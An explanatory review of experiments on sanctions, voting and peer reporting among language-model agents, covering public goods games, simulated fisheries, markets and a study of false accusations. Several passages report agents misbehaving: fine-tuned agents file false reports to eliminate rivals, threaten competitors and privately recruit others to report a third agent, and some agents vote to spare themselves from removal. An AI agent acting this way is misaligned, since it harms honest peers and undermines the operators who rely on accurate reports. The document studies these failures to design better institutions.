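The position paper by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues focuses on sanctions but does not call for more of them. It distinguishes a sanction from the things that make it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. A 20-point fine could work very differently in two institutions, depending on whether the agent can tell what it did wrong and can regain its standing.

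The governance graph does well on three of these criteria, since its notices explain the penalty, its fines rise in steps, and its credits undo the fines. Its legitimacy is weaker, at least by Ostrom's standards, because the firms had no part in making the rules and could not appeal. Pitt and colleagues designed an institution with both votes and appeals. Whether language-model agents comply more readily with rules they voted for is an empirical question, and the agents' view of legitimacy may not be the one that matters most. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that humans should have a say in the values built into these institutions for as long as humans bear the consequences.

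*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions, and varying the model, the task, the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the routes to repair. This is much easier with software than with villages, because a researcher can restart the same agents with one rule changed, whereas Ostrom could not rerun Valencia's irrigation system without its guards.

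### Rivals that denounce one another

Fixed rules also tend to become inadequate as agents become more capable than the people who wrote the rules. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, proposed a different solution in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). He expects that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying. He would have them compete to expose one another, as opposing lawyers or rival companies do, instead of trying to control them all from above. An AI that helped stop harm might earn more memory or processing power. He calls this reciprocal accountability and argues that nothing else has ever restrained powerful people.

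Rivals can hold each other to account only if each is a distinct individual, so Brin wants every capable AI to have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel". The kernel is a piece of the AI that stays in one specific computer, though the AI could do most of its work elsewhere. Anyone dealing with the AI could query the kernel to confirm its identity, and refuse to do business if the check failed. A registered AI would have to vouch for any less capable system that had no kernel.

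Brin proposes a large reward for a true report, which corresponds to r in the inspection game. Unlike the Oracle, his monitors would not need every offence defined in advance. But a rival that gains processing power from a conviction also has a reason to make false accusations, and Brin leaves the procedure for judging accusations to others. Competition also does not guarantee that rivals will report each other. In the market experiment, the two rival firms usually found it more profitable to divide the market when there was no governance. Brin admits that cheats always threaten to corrupt this kind of competition, and he calls for AIs of roughly equal strength. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he also wants them to have diverse designs. He argues from human history and offers no experiment with AI systems.

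### Agents are not villagers

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group pursuing goals has to solve the same problems of organising, whatever its members are made of. The paper fits the failures in a collection of 1,642 records of multi-agent systems almost perfectly into a list of those problems. But the solutions villagers found may not work for software. A farmer caught stealing water in Valencia was still the same farmer the next day, with the same plot and the same neighbours, whereas a software agent may not have a lasting identity or stay in the same group.

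A company that runs all five agents on a shared budget can reproduce much of this because it decides which agents exist, issues their credentials and keeps their records. Nobody has that control over agents from many owners on the open internet. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) does not count such a network as a society if the agents have no shared rules or means of settling disputes, however often they interact.

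Graduated sanctions are especially vulnerable to agents that change identity. Suppose a violation gains an agent 4 points, the chance of a check is 0.2, and the fine is 5 points for a first offence and 20 for any later one. The expected fine for a first violation is 1 point, so the agent gains 3 points on average. For a later violation, the expected fine is 4 points, which is just enough to deter it. But an agent that can return under a new name after each fine is always treated as a first offender, so it gains an average of 3 points every time. To deter it, the agent would have to lose at least 15 points whenever it took a new name, since 0.2 × (5 + 15) = 4. A deposit or a waiting period for newcomers could impose that loss, though it would also fall on honest newcomers.

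Copying causes problems even when no agent has broken a rule. An agent entitled to 20 hours could register four copies and claim 100 hours and five votes. If one copy cheats, suspending it leaves four others that would probably do the same.

Several proposals try to create the missing identity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a proposal by Tomašev and others to give agents permanent cryptographic identities and keep tamper-resistant records of their actions. A key shows only that the actor holds it, and two copies of an agent could hold the same one. Brin's kernel is meant to be harder to fake because it ties the identity to a physical machine. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds formal membership, with rights and duties, and an induction process for newly created agents.

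A lasting identity still doesn't give an agent a memory. A farmer remembers being fined, but an agent whose operator clears its context between tasks starts each task with no knowledge of the last. In the market experiment, the system supplied the memory by including up to 30 rounds of market history, the firm's own notes and its current standing in every prompt. Without something like this, an agent can lose resources to a sanction without learning anything from it.

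It is also unclear which penalties would deter an agent. The fines in the market experiment mattered because each firm was prompted to maximise profit. Losing computing time might deter an agent whose only goal is to finish a task, but a fine might not. An agent about to be shut down may have no future access to lose.

Rules can instead penalise whoever built or runs the agent. Srinivasan (2026) argues for rules that divide liability among developers whose agents acted together, and for identity standards that link each agent to its developer, because even perfect logs are of little use if nobody can tell who is responsible for the agents they record. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest that societies could also attach particular rights and responsibilities to the AI system itself, without first deciding whether it is a person in any deeper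 sense. Such a system would presumably need its own assets for a fine to have any effect. If the developer pays instead, the fine changes the agent's behaviour only once the developer retrains, restricts or replaces it.

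## What language-model agents do with the power to punish

People in laboratory games pay to punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it. Language-model agents with the same power seldom use it, and they sometimes punish the agents that contributed most. They have done better in a simulated fishery where a majority vote returns an overfisher's catch to the lake.

### A lake without fines

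Several of these experiments adapt GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, the program reveals every agent's catch, and the agents discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. A full lake can therefore support a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

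GovSim has no fines, so an agent that objects to another's catch can only say so. Across the fishery and two similar scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested. Its groups sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, while most models never did. Overuse rose by about 22% when the researchers removed discussion, but the agents hardly ever used discussion to discipline one another. Excuses and punishment together made up about 1% of what they said.

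Piatti and colleagues then let four GPT-4o agents interact for three months before adding a newcomer prompted to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less, and in others the resource collapsed.

Newer models still get widely different results on the same lake, which Rehm used in the lawmaking experiment described in the previous section. In the version without laws and with plenty of fish, GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents fed in all five runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all five, usually within three rounds.

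### Agents that would rather reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's project, which multiplied the total by 1.6 and split it equally among the members.

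Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents couldn't talk, and the software changed their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular player in later rounds. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

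The comparison with people comes from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, which had the same choice of groups.

| Players | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
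| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. This may be partly because a reward moves a token from one agent to another without changing the group's total, while a token spent on punishment destroys four.

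Llama agents contributed as much as humans did, with hardly any punishment. The experiment can't establish that the threat of punishment kept them generous, because the agents chose their own groups, and a model that tends to contribute may also tend to pick the group with rules.

Where agents did punish, it sharply reduced their earnings. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, so the 14.9 tokens that GPT-4o-mini contributed should have raised its earnings from 40 to about 49 a round. It earned 41.4. Nothing else in the game destroys tokens, so punishment must account for the missing 7.5, most of the gain from cooperation. GPT-4o contributed slightly less, almost never punished, and earned 48.1, the most of any model. Ostrom's laboratory groups also punished too much when they could fine one another without talking first.

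The o1 and o3-mini models in the lower half of the table are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They all contributed less than any of the other models. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer, often with the justification that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

### Punishment that falls on contributors

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured how punishment affects contributions by running the same game with and without it. The game was the one Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had run in 16 cities, with the same groups of four, 20 tokens a round, and punishment that took three tokens from the target for each token the punisher spent. The agents were copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Teo tested six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters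 (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

Among people, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, contributions fell slightly at every size. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means that agents who contributed more were punished more.

| Model size (billions) | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
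| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

At three model sizes, the agents clearly punished high contributors, which gives an agent a reason to contribute less. This doesn't seem to be retaliation. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next, and at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the agents already targeted the highest contributors in round one, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate for.

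But misdirected punishment can't be the whole explanation. Contributions fell most with the 3-billion-parameter model, where punishment was unrelated to how much agents contributed. The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors, as people usually do, and its agents still contributed slightly less.

Part of the answer is probably that there was less for punishment to fix. People's contributions decline over ten rounds if nobody can punish, whereas the agents' generally held steady or rose. The 7-billion-parameter agents gave about as much without punishment as people gave with it. Teo also found little sign that the agents changed their play during a game. If they didn't adjust, being fined would not have led them to contribute more.

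The exact size of these falls deserves little weight. Teo called the sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment while keeping its cost the same. At 14 billion parameters, the final contribution ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the word, a much larger difference than the 2.2 tokens in the table. At 7 billion, agents that could charge a "fee" contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than agents with no sanctions. Teo attributes the lower contributions to the sanction's economic cost because no word consistently lowered contributions more than the others. None of the tests varied the cost, so this is an inference by elimination.

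Punishment can sustain cooperation among language-model agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes one run of a public goods game in which agents without punishment started out contributing 46% of what they could and ended at zero. With punishment, they started at 49%, rose to 56% and stayed there, even though they punished each other only at the beginning. One run is weak evidence, but the contrast with Teo's agents makes sense, because these agents would have stopped contributing without punishment and they responded to fines.

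### A market that did worse with fines

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave 18 traders running on DeepSeek-V3 the power to fine. Each trader produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A trader could cheat by taking goods and delivering nothing in return. The researchers told every agent in its prompt that it had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise its own total utility. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 programmed cheats in three waves. They compared eight sets of rules, five of which appear here. The figures are the honest agents' average utility, summed over the rounds.

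| Rules | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats arrive | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A neutral mediator can carry out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Victims can pay to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Any agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

The market where agents could fine one another came last of the eight. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free riding, but free riding alone wouldn't produce this result. If no agent pays to fine another, the market is the same as one with only talk and should earn about as much. Instead it earned 43% less, and it was already 41% behind before the first cheat arrived. Either the agents did fine one another and lost by it, or having the option to fine disrupted their trading, or the result was due to chance. Each set of rules was run only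 once, so it is hard to tell which.

When both traders handed a deal to the mediator, it exchanged the goods itself, so neither could take the other's goods without giving up its own. Preventing cheating in this way, instead of punishing it, is called regimentation. It worked here because a program can verify whether goods have changed hands.

### Putting the fish back

The fines in these games punish the offender without restoring what the group lost. In a fishery, a penalty can also restore the loss, because the stolen fish can go back into the lake.

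*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) compared restitution with deterrence in a standard fishing game. A single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two to three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. The agents were then allowed to vote on sanctions, and a majority could immediately return the offender's catch to the lake. This improved outcomes by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs each. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch after a delay was less effective.

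The way fish stocks regrow in GovSim's lake may explain why. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons and an outsider takes 50, leaving 10. If the group returns the 50 tons at once, 60 tons are in the water when the fish breed, and the lake is full again the next month. If the group ejects the outsider but lets it keep the fish, the remaining 10 tons grow only to 20, and the other four would have to stop fishing for three months to refill the lake. Had the outsider taken 56 tons, the stock would have fallen below the point of collapse, and ejection would not have saved it. If the group returns the fish a month late, they miss one round of breeding, and the lake starts that month with 70 tons instead of 100.

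Returning the catch to the lake also deters overfishing if the vote passes more than 80% of the time, because an agent then keeps more fish on average by taking its honest 10 tons than by taking 50 and risking all of it. But the lake recovers even if the outsider learns nothing, which matters if the outsider is as unresponsive as some of Teo's agents.

Deciding punishments by majority vote probably helps too. When each agent punishes on its own, one confused player can fine the most generous member of the group. If each of five voters picks the wrong target 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 16% of the time. However, copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real gain could be much smaller. Voting also protects the group only while the cheats are in the minority.

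Two of the newer models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, restrained the outsider partly through conversation. *Restitution Over Deterrence* concludes from this contrast that formal enforcement works because it doesn't depend on how socially responsive the agents are.

Returning what was taken may not have the same advantage over ejection for every resource. In the running example, an agent that takes 10 extra processor-hours has used them up and can't return them. The company could deduct 10 hours from the agent's allocation the next day instead. The delay does less harm here because leftover processor-hours don't grow into more, and the budget resets to 100 every morning. For the same reason, ejecting the thief would protect the other four agents from the next day on, although the company would lose that agent's work. Returning what was taken is most valuable for resources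 that grow from what is left, or that the thief hasn't consumed yet, such as money or storage space.

### Good laws that agents vote down

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the sanctions, but in Rehm's fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, the agents wrote their own. Their votes help explain why lawmaking made so little difference when fish were scarce. The agents passed 531 of their 2,171 valid proposals.

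| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of those that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, when the test run named the member | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, when it would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The most popular laws were catch limits, and by default an agent that exceeded its limit lost the whole excess. So the agents were fairly willing to approve something close to restitution, but they rejected almost every proposal to remove a named member.

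In the harshest version of the game, the lake could eventually sustain a catch of only 28 units a round, enough for four of the five agents, who each needed seven. Four could have survived if the group had removed one member early enough, but the agents rarely proposed this. Of the 118 proposals that named members to remove, 91 would have expelled at least two, often including the agent proposing it. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, three of whom voted for it, and that run was the only one of the 40 to reach the end without starvation.

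Some of the voting was self-interested. Rules often described whom to remove without naming anyone, so agents learned only from the test run whom their own proposals would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85% of the time when it would remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when it would remove Qwen itself.

Rehm reran a vote on a law for removing agents, with different notes attached to the ballot. A note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided, cut support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points. A note that the removed agent would not survive cut support by only 10. Agents that are reluctant to expel a peer might therefore be more willing to do so at the end of a graduated process, though Rehm didn't test a law that met the conditions.

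When one agent could enact any valid law without a vote, every removal passed, but only 15% of runs ended without starvation, compared with 2.5% under majority voting. The difference was not statistically significant. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5%. In ten of those eleven runs, the agents shared out the reserve and kept all five members, so the question of whom to expel hardly arose.

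### When more reasoning helps

Extended reasoning also raised survival in Rehm's harshest fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%. Agents that reasoned at length proposed and passed more removals, and all eleven of their successful runs involved a smaller group. This seems to contradict *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where the reasoning models were the free riders.

The games reward different behavior. In a public goods game, an agent earns more in any single round by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do, so a model that works out the textbook solution will contribute less. In the fishery, an agent that helps empty the lake will soon have nothing to eat, so even a selfish agent that thinks further ahead has a reason to hold back, or to support a rule that makes everyone hold back. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

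Another simulated fishery produced similar evidence. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents had to learn from experience how catches turn into payoffs. They could see how a few peers were doing, pay to punish one of them, and vote on a shared norm written in plain language. When fish regrew quickly, groups running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than groups running on any other model and often reached the 50-round limit. Groups running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its target catch early and later raised it cautiously, whereas GPT-4o left its target almost unchanged.

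The study is less informative about punishment itself. Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds in a version with simple programmed agents, and cooperation then collapsed faster. They did not repeat this test with language models, but instead removed the vote and the information about how peers were doing. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 overall. Shared norms and learning from others therefore seem to help language models, but how much punishment adds is unknown.

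An institution's effect also depends on the model and is hard to predict. When fish were plentiful, adding lawmaking raised the number of successful runs from zero to four out of five for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the number fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4. These samples are tiny, but a company that tested its sanctions on one model would have little basis for assuming that they work on another.

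### From games to working agents

Games are useful for finding rules that fail even under easy conditions. If agents can't fine the right players when they can see everyone's contribution, they are unlikely to do better with messy usage logs. Researchers can also rerun a game with the same group and one rule changed, as Teo did. Games are much less useful for predicting how often deployed agents will cheat or punish.

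One reason is the wording of the agents' instructions. In Rehm's replayed ballots, when the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while a sentence about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. A working agent may have pages of instructions from its developer and its user, and any of them could have a similar effect. The traders in Ng and Shen's market were instructed to be selfish, and a company would be unlikely to give that instruction to agents that share its budget.

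Economists have written about public goods games for decades, so a model may be repeating what it learned about them in training instead of responding to the situation. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly for this reason. A fine in a game also only changes a number in the prompt, so losing tool access halfway through a real task could affect an agent quite differently.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compares how models play a set of cooperation games with how well teams of them perform on scientific tasks, and offers some evidence that the two are linked. In one of the games, agents can spend a token to take two from a member of their own group who has overused a shared resource. If the link in the paper's title holds for other kinds of work, such games could be an easy way to screen models before they share a budget.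 Knowing which models cooperate better would not be enough to predict how a particular group behaves when one member starts to cheat.

The biggest gap is probably that, in most of these games, the software gives players accurate information about what others have contributed or taken, so nobody has to investigate a suspicion or decide whether to believe an accusation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adapts the GovSim fishery to let agents report one another, which makes it possible to study the effects of false reports.

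## Peer reporting and false accusations

If an accusation can remove a competitor, an agent may have a reason to accuse innocent peers. Suppose the company with five agents removes any agent that a peer reports, then divides the 100 processor-hours among the rest. Getting one honest peer removed raises the accuser's share from 20 hours a day to 25, a gain of 2 points a day if each hour is worth 0.4 points. If an agent loses nothing by filing a report and nobody checks it, a selfish agent gains by reporting all four of its peers.

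Brin's proposal for AIs that expose one another left this problem open. Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt studied it with language-model agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. They let agents remove one another by filing a report, then compared four ways to limit the damage from false reports.

### Three competitions

The marketing simulation has 16, 32 or 64 agents, each advertising a different product on a social media site. Every round, each agent writes a post, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best or abstain. An agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory adverts, among other things.

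In the chatbot simulation, the agents are rival chatbot services. Each round, the software pairs them at random and gives both agents in a pair the same user request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner earns 1 point. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and cover harmful content, privacy and accuracy.

The fishery is a larger version of the GovSim lake, with 4 to 20 agents and 3,000 fish. Each agent can take up to 100 fish a round and sees what the others took. The stock can replace at most 225 fish a round, so 20 agents can sustainably catch about 11 fish each per round. The rules require agents to fish sustainably and be honest about their catches.

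A run lasts up to 15 rounds. In each round, an agent can report any number of others, once each, and must give a reason. The instructions describe reporting violations as every agent's responsibility and warn that a report may get its target banned. A banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. The others see who was banned but not who reported them, which makes it hard to retaliate. Reporting is also free, so agents have little reason to leave it to others, unlike in the games where punishment cost tokens.

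Half of the agents in each group are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the bad agents by fine-tuning (further training) Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved marketing, chatbot contests or fishing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The good agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so any difference between the two comes from the content of the training.

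In other runs, the bad agents got their character from a prompt instead of extra training. One prompt instructed the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but did not mention reports. Another added a hint that the agent could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit prompt instructed it to use reports for this purpose. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt with a request to report the violations they saw.

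### Reports as a weapon

In the first experiment, any report removed its target immediately. A separate language model judged whether each agent had broken a rule, and a report counted as false if the judge found no violation by the target.

Despite instructions to comply, the fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones. In marketing and the chatbot contest, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports were also false. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones in both simulations, so following the rules gave an agent almost no protection.

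Nobody had trained these agents to abuse reports. Some explained their motive in their written reasoning. One marketing agent reported another for selling a competing product, adding that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few bad agents sent private messages asking others to report a third agent, or threatened to report a competitor to gain leverage over it.

The marketing result is better evidence than the chatbot result that agents found this strategy by themselves. Agents in early trials of the chatbot contest rarely filed reports, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to think about how to improve their leaderboard standing and whether their last opponent had broken a rule they should report. Good and bad agents got the same reminder, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own, but mentioning leaderboard standing and reporting together may have suggested the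 strategy.

The judge also missed some violations. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the agents and found violations by 13% of those the judge had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot contest and 37% in the fishery. Some reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate. The same error affects the good agents' reports, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Ye and Steinhardt found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with another open model, GPT-OSS-120B. In marketing, increasing the fine-tuning from 10,000 to 20,000 examples made the bad agents file more false reports and the good agents file more accurate ones.

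Group size made no clear difference, which is odd if the agents were calculating their gains. If 16 agents split 64 votes evenly, each gets 4, and removing one rival gives every survivor about 0.27 more. With 64 agents, the gain is only about 0.016 votes. The bad agents seem to have acted on the general idea that fewer rivals are better, without working out how much better.

### Why the fishery was different

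In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports, and the group lost bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt argue that the fishery differs because rivals in the other two simulations are interchangeable. A marketing agent, for example, can pick up a removed rival's votes whether or not the rival was honest. In the fishery, an agent that takes 100 fish a round reduces everyone's future catch much more than one that takes 11, so even a selfish agent has a good reason to report the one taking 100.

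But this is only a difference of degree, because removing an honest fisher also leaves more fish for the others. A purely selfish agent would therefore report everybody, starting with the greediest. The same is true of the five agents that share a computing budget. Removing a thief that takes 30 hours raises each of the others from 17.5 hours to 25, while removing an honest agent raises them from 20 to 25. Accurate reports may also be easier to make in the fishery, where agents see the exact size of every catch, than in marketing, where an agent has to judge whether a claim about a product is deceptive.

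The agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the fine-tuned agents did, and these accusations removed most of the group within three rounds. In marketing and the chatbot contest, the same prompt increased false reports only modestly, but the rate approached that of the fine-tuned agents when the prompt also included a hint about abusing the system.

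Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the fine-tuned agents adapted their reports to the situation, while the prompted agents were following an instruction to be aggressive. That is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because only the prompted agents ran on a reasoning version of the model.

### Checking the accusation, then punishing the accuser

One remedy for false accusations is to check each report before removing an agent. Leaving the checks to other agents could be risky. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents in a simulation called Emergence World 2 accepted false information from one another without verifying it and voted to remove a peer.

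Ye and Steinhardt used a separate model to check accusations. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the agents and takes little compute to run. This verifier reads the rules, the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds and the accuser's reason. It gives a score of 0 for no violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain or 1 for a clear violation. Only a score of 1 removes the accused. The verifier can't see the agents' private reasoning, because a real platform usually couldn't either.

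Even this small verifier helped, but a false accuser loses nothing when the verifier rejects its report, so it can report the same target again in the next round. Suppose the verifier wrongly convicts an innocent agent 10% of the time and its errors are independent. An accuser that reports the same innocent agent in all 15 rounds then has a 79% chance of getting it removed. The platform also has to pay for a check on every report, so an agent can raise the platform's costs by filing many accusations.

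The next mechanism removes the accuser if the verifier rejects its report. This deters flooding, but it treats an honest mistake the same way as a deliberate lie. If the verifier accepts an agent's reports 90% of the time, the agent has a 65% chance of being removed by its tenth report. A sensible agent might stop reporting, even when it sees a real violation.

### Giving each accuser a reputation

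The two remaining mechanisms keep a record of how reliable each accuser has been. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected x of them, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + x).

This is a standard Bayesian estimate of the chance that the agent's next report is valid. Its prior treats each new agent as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, so every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3.

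A report adds the accuser's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The verifier runs a check only when this score reaches 2/3. It then updates the reputation of every agent whose report contributed, and the score returns to zero. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check. But after one false report, the agent's reputation falls to 2/4, so its next accusation needs support from another report.

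An agent can protect its reputation by mixing accurate reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. To make this harder, they first considered counting each false report three times. But under that rule, an agent that keeps a fixed mix of true and false reports still reaches a stable reputation and can hold it indefinitely. In the final mechanism, the first false report therefore counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on. This graduated sanction reduces the accuser's influence without removing the accuser.

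The last column shows how many more reports an agent with 5 valid and 10 false reports would need to file against one target to trigger a check, if nobody else reported that target.

| How false reports count | Formula | Reputation | Reports needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as valid ones | (2 + v) / (3 + v + x) | 7/18 = 0.39 | 2 |
| Three times as much | (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3x) | 7/38 = 0.18 | 4 |
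| Three times as much, and escalating | (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + x)) | 7/173 = 0.04 | 17 |

An agent can report a given target only once a round, so it could not file 17 reports against one target in a 15-round run. Under the escalating rule, this agent's accusations would matter only if other agents made the same accusations.

The rules also differ in how many valid reports are needed to offset false ones. To keep its reputation at 2/3 or above, an agent needs two valid reports for every false one under equal weights, and six under the threefold rule. Under the escalating rule, it needs 6 valid reports to offset the first false one, 12 more for the second and 18 more for the third. An agent that files 300 reports could therefore make up to 100 of them false under equal weights, 42 under the threefold rule and 9 under the escalating rule.

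The escalating rule drives down the reputation of any agent that keeps making mistakes, however rare they are, and a short simulation would not show this. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. A system meant to run for months would probably have to let old mistakes expire, which would also benefit deliberate liars.

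### Which mechanism did best

Ye and Steinhardt tested five mechanisms: removal on any report, verification first, removal of the false reporter, equal-weight reputation and escalating reputation. They did not simulate the fixed threefold rule. The 12 settings combined three environments with four kinds of bad agent.

For each mechanism, they tracked what share of violators and what share of compliant agents it had removed by each round. The score below compares this record with random removal, which scores 1. Higher scores are better, and a score below 1 means the mechanism was worse than chance at singling out violators.

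| Setting | Any report | Verify first | Remove false reporter | Equal reputation | Escalating reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
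| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

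The escalating rule came first in four of the 12 settings and second in seven, and its worst score was 1.77. Removing the false reporter came first more often, in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at or ordered abuse. Agents with these prompts make so many false accusations that this rule removes them quickly. The reputation rules only take away their influence, and leave them in place until another agent's report removes them.

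The same harsh penalty backfires when bad agents are less blatant. With fine-tuned agents in the chatbot contest, removing the false reporter scored 0.72, the lowest result in the table and worse than acting on every report. The verifier sometimes rejected a good agent's report because either the agent or the verifier had made a mistake, and the agent was then removed. A designer who knows that some agents are aggressively abusing reports might accept that risk, but otherwise the escalating rule is safer.

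With fine-tuned agents in the fishery, equal-weight reputation did much better than the escalating rule (7.65 against 4.47). Bad agents' reports were mostly accurate there, so a heavy penalty for occasional errors may have silenced useful accusers.

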